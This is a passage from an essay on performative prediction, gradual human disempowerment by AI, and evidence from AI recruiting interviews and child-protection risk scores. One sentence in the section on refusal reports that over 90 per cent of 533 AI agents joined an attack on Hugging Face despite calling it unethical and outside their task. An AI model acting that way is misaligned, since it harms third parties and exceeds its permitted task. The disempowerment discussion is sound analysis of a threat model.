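### Predictions that change what they predict

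*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a forecast *performative* when it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank charges a customer more interest because it predicts a high risk of default, and the higher payments increase that risk.

Suppose that 6 per cent of a group of borrowers default at the ordinary interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk leads the bank to charge enough extra to add 0.4 points:

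actual default rate = 6% + 0.4 × predicted default rate

The bank predicts a default rate of 6 per cent and observes 8.4. It retrains its model on the new data, predicts 8.4 and observes about 9.4. After more rounds, the prediction and the outcome settle at 10 per cent. The model would now pass an accuracy check, although four in every ten defaults happen because of the forecast. If each point of predicted risk added more than one point of actual risk, each retraining would raise the forecast by more than the last.

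Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. They prove that retraining reaches such a model if outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the forecasts and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

A stable model may still not have the smallest possible error. One of their examples, with figures filled in, has two groups of people. Without any forecast, an event happens to 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other. A forecast moves the real rate further from 50 per cent, by a fifth of the distance between the forecast and 50. Retraining settles on forecasts of 75 and 25 per cent, which match the real rates. But forecasts of 83 and 17 per cent would have a smaller average squared error. They are too extreme, but they push the real rates to about 77 and 23 per cent, and individual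 outcomes are easier to predict when they are closer to certain. Software that minimized this error, allowing for its own influence, would therefore make the two groups' outcomes more unequal.

Nobody in these examples has to cheat, which is one difference from gaming a target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also rejects the idea that performative prediction is just another name for Goodhart's law. A forecast can also be made in order to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness to prevent it. If doctors treat patients flagged by a model and most stay well, the new data will make those patients look low-risk. A model retrained on that data may stop flagging similar patients, who will then go untreated.

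Analysts created such loops too, including the one between bombing and hamlet scores in Vietnam. But people had to order each round of strikes, and one of them could in principle have asked what was lowering the scores. A program that retrains itself every night will repeat the loop unless its designers included a way to detect it.

### Who can refuse?

The moulders at Watertown Arsenal could walk out because the army needed their castings, and New York's firefighters could defeat RAND's plans for evening crews because the city needed them to do the work. When software carries out a decision itself, workers can't block it by refusing to do the work, whether the decision is good or bad.

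Human refusal was never very reliable, as the helicopter crews in the Mekong Delta showed. Developers can train AI systems to refuse too, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the same concern to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Voters and consumers influence these systems deliberately, but a government also needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives it a reason to educate people and not to mistreat them too badly, even without elections. That reason weakens if AI does most of the work.

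This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seizing power. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Where a market or bureaucracy already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. People's loss of influence in one area can then spread to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying. A government could tax those companies and share out the proceeds, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people might eventually be unable to influence what happens or even to secure basic necessities.

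Their nearest real example is the *rentier state*, a government that lives on oil or similar revenue and so depends less on its citizens' taxes. Such governments tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But even they need people to run the police and the army, so they can't show what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

The most direct objection has been to the economic part of the argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, points out that after wages disappeared, income would go to the people who still owned companies, land and computers. This would concentrate power among a few people instead of taking it from everyone. Those few would have a strong interest in keeping control, and if their AI systems gave them truthful information, they could see the danger and cooperate to avoid it. The notes include a guess that a disaster in which all humans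 lose power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. They also argue that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be an improvement because people are often selfish and incompetent.

This objection narrows the claim but gives most people little comfort. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income. If that share went to owners instead, a worker with no savings would have no income unless the owners or the government chose to support him.

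Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kulveit and colleagues' scenario leaves out conflict. He reads it as including feedback that makes the risk worse but none that slows it, such as organized resistance. The American unions' success against stopwatch studies gives him some support, but those workers still had labour to withhold.

Institutions might protect people after they had lost that leverage. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that institutions which impose losses on the stronger side for conflict work only while those losses are large compared with what AI can produce. Laws could still bind after that, but protection would then depend on whoever enforced them. In the paper's model, people who control the AI can stay above their baseline even if it isn't aligned, until it is almost independent of them, while everyone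 else needs highly aligned AI much earlier. This fits the objection about ownership and makes concentrated power look like the nearer danger. Both sides are reasoning about societies that nobody has observed, so neither can offer much direct evidence.

### What learning systems can do better

Companies could once easily set aside findings like Yankelovich's about small cars, because reading hundreds of interviews took a long time and the conclusions were hard to compare with numerical data. Language models can now read or conduct such interviews in large numbers, so companies have less excuse for leaving the interviews out.

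Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested AI interviewers in a recruitment firm. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), and the researchers randomly assigned these to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. In every case, human recruiters decided whom to hire, using the interview and a standardized test. AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers than human interviews, 18 per cent more job starts and 17 per cent more applicants still employed after 30 days, although professional recruiters had forecast that they would do worse.

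Suppose human interviews lead to 100 offers, 60 job starts and 50 people still employed after a month. AI interviews would lead to about 112 offers, 71 starts and 58 or 59 people still employed. About the same share of new workers would stay, so the firm seems to have found more suitable people without lowering its standard. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* attributes the result to AI agents being better at detecting signals relevant to hiring.

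A month's employment is still only a proxy for doing the job well. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* also warns that an automated conversation can reward a way of speaking unrelated to the work. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7 per cent of the AI interviews, and that recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from them.

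Learning systems can also keep testing their own decisions. Cecil Gordon's trial with one squadron took five months, and a busy organization could seldom run many like it. The bank could program its system to charge the ordinary interest rate to a random 1 per cent of the borrowers it considered risky. Of these, 6 per cent would default, compared with 10 per cent of the rest, and the bank would learn how much of the risk its higher rate was creating. The ability to change decisions quickly makes mistakes hard to trace, but it can also help to find them if someone designs the test. Where a wrong decision could injure somebody, such tests raise the same objection as other experiments on people.

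Consistency is another advantage. Two time-study men could set different tasks for the same job, whereas software can apply one standard to everyone. Even Kulveit and colleagues expect that governments run largely by AI might have less petty corruption and more efficient services. But when the rule is flawed, software repeats the same mistake in case after case, as Robodebt did.

The strongest evidence comes from a trial in child protection, because it measured harm to children. Agencies can't investigate every report of abuse or neglect. In California, most children whom investigators first confirmed as victims between 2014 and 2019 had an earlier report that nobody investigated. In the trial, described in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), the teams that chose which reports to investigate had access to an algorithm's risk score for a random set of families. The algorithm used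 records that the workers could already see to rate, from 1 to 20, a child's risk of later entering foster care.

The score was a questionable proxy, because entering foster care depends partly on the agency's own decisions. The researchers judged the tool by hospital records rather than by how well it predicted those decisions, and found that access to it reduced admissions for child injuries by 29 per cent. The trial had a sample of 4,681, and serious injuries are fairly rare, so the true effect could be noticeably larger or smaller. Grimon and Mills also report that the tool made outcomes more equal, and that the agency placed fewer Black children under surveillance.

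Workers examined the other information more carefully when the algorithm drew attention to it, rather than simply following the score. The trial compared teams that had the score with teams that did not. It therefore gives good reason to let people use such a tool, but it can't show what would happen if the tool chose the investigations by itself.
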